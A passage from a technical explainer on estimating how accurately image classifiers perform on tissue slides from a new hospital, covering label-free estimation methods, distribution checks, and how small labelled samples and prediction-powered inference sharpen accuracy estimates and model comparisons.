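More recent methods use evidence other than agreement between similar models. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use predictions from CLIP. They rescale CLIP's scores to match the tested model's confidence, blend the two sets of predictions, and count how often the tested model is close enough to the blend. The average error over 18 test sets was 6.5 points, against 6.7 for the best earlier method. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, another foundation model, raised the error to 7.3 points, a larger change than the improvement over the earlier method. None of the ten source datasets contains tissue, and a model trained on web images may be unreliable there.

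*ALSA* (2025) estimates accuracy from the tested model's raw output scores. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, its estimates stay close to the true accuracy even when accuracy has dropped by more than 30%. As with the pooled plots discussed earlier, this doesn't show that the method can rank models on Gaussian noise alone.

On tissue, one result is about choosing between checkpoints rather than estimating accuracy. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) compares ordinary validation with validation on pseudo-labels, which are provisional labels that a model assigns to the new hospital's patches. The checkpoint chosen by ordinary validation scored 53.1% at the fifth hospital, while the one chosen with pseudo-labels scored 73.2%, as high as the one chosen with the true labels. That match was partly luck, since over three random starts, validation on pseudo-labels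 selected epochs 1, 2 and 13, and validation on the true labels selected 1, 5 and 2.

No method that estimates accuracy without labels can work for every shift. Two hospitals could in principle supply identical images but label them by different rules, and a method that uses only the images would have to give the same estimate for both.

### Checks before relying on ID accuracy

A developer with unlabelled images from the new source can start with the agreement plot. The models should differ in architecture, or at least in the random starting weights of their last layers, and should cover a reasonable range of ID accuracy. If the agreements scatter by many percentage points, ID accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between the models. If they fall on a line, the developer should still count how often each model predicts each class on both sources. In the stain example, the agreement plot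 doesn't reveal the failure, but the share of patches classified as tumour jumps from 50% to 96%. A real change in how common tumours are would also move this share, so a jump is a reason to collect labels but doesn't prove that the models have failed.

### What a small labelled sample adds

A small labelled sample can reveal a large reversal or large differences between models, but not small ones. With 200 independent examples, the estimated accuracy of a model whose true accuracy is 75% has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. The examples should come from as many slides as possible, since 200 patches taken evenly from ten slides give only as much information as about 103 independent ones if the within-slide correlation is 0.05.

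Unlabelled data can stretch the sample a little further. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* builds on a method for estimating averages, and accuracy is an average of ones and zeros. Let f be a model's confidence in its answer and c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

estimated accuracy = average f on unlabelled data + average (c − f) on labelled data

Suppose the model's average confidence is 90% on the unlabelled patches and 91% on the labelled ones, of which it classifies 74% correctly. It is overconfident by 17 points on the labelled patches, so the estimated accuracy is 90 − 17, or 73%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the confidences are, provided that both sets are random samples from the same source, but its precision depends on the confidences. A refined version weights them by how informative they are. With plenty of unlabelled data, it reduces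 the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between f and c. A correlation of 0.5 would lower the standard error from 3.1 to 2.7 points, and uninformative confidences would bring no gain.

Choosing between two models takes fewer labels, because examples on which they agree can't affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose two tumour classifiers disagree on 12% of the new patches. An expert labels 100 of those, picked at random, and finds the first model right on 65 and the second right on the other 35. The first model is then more accurate by 0.12 × (65% − 35%), or 3.6 points, with a standard error of 1.1 points if the patches are independent. Labelling 100 patches picked at random from the whole set would give a standard error of 3.4 points, too large to tell the models apart.
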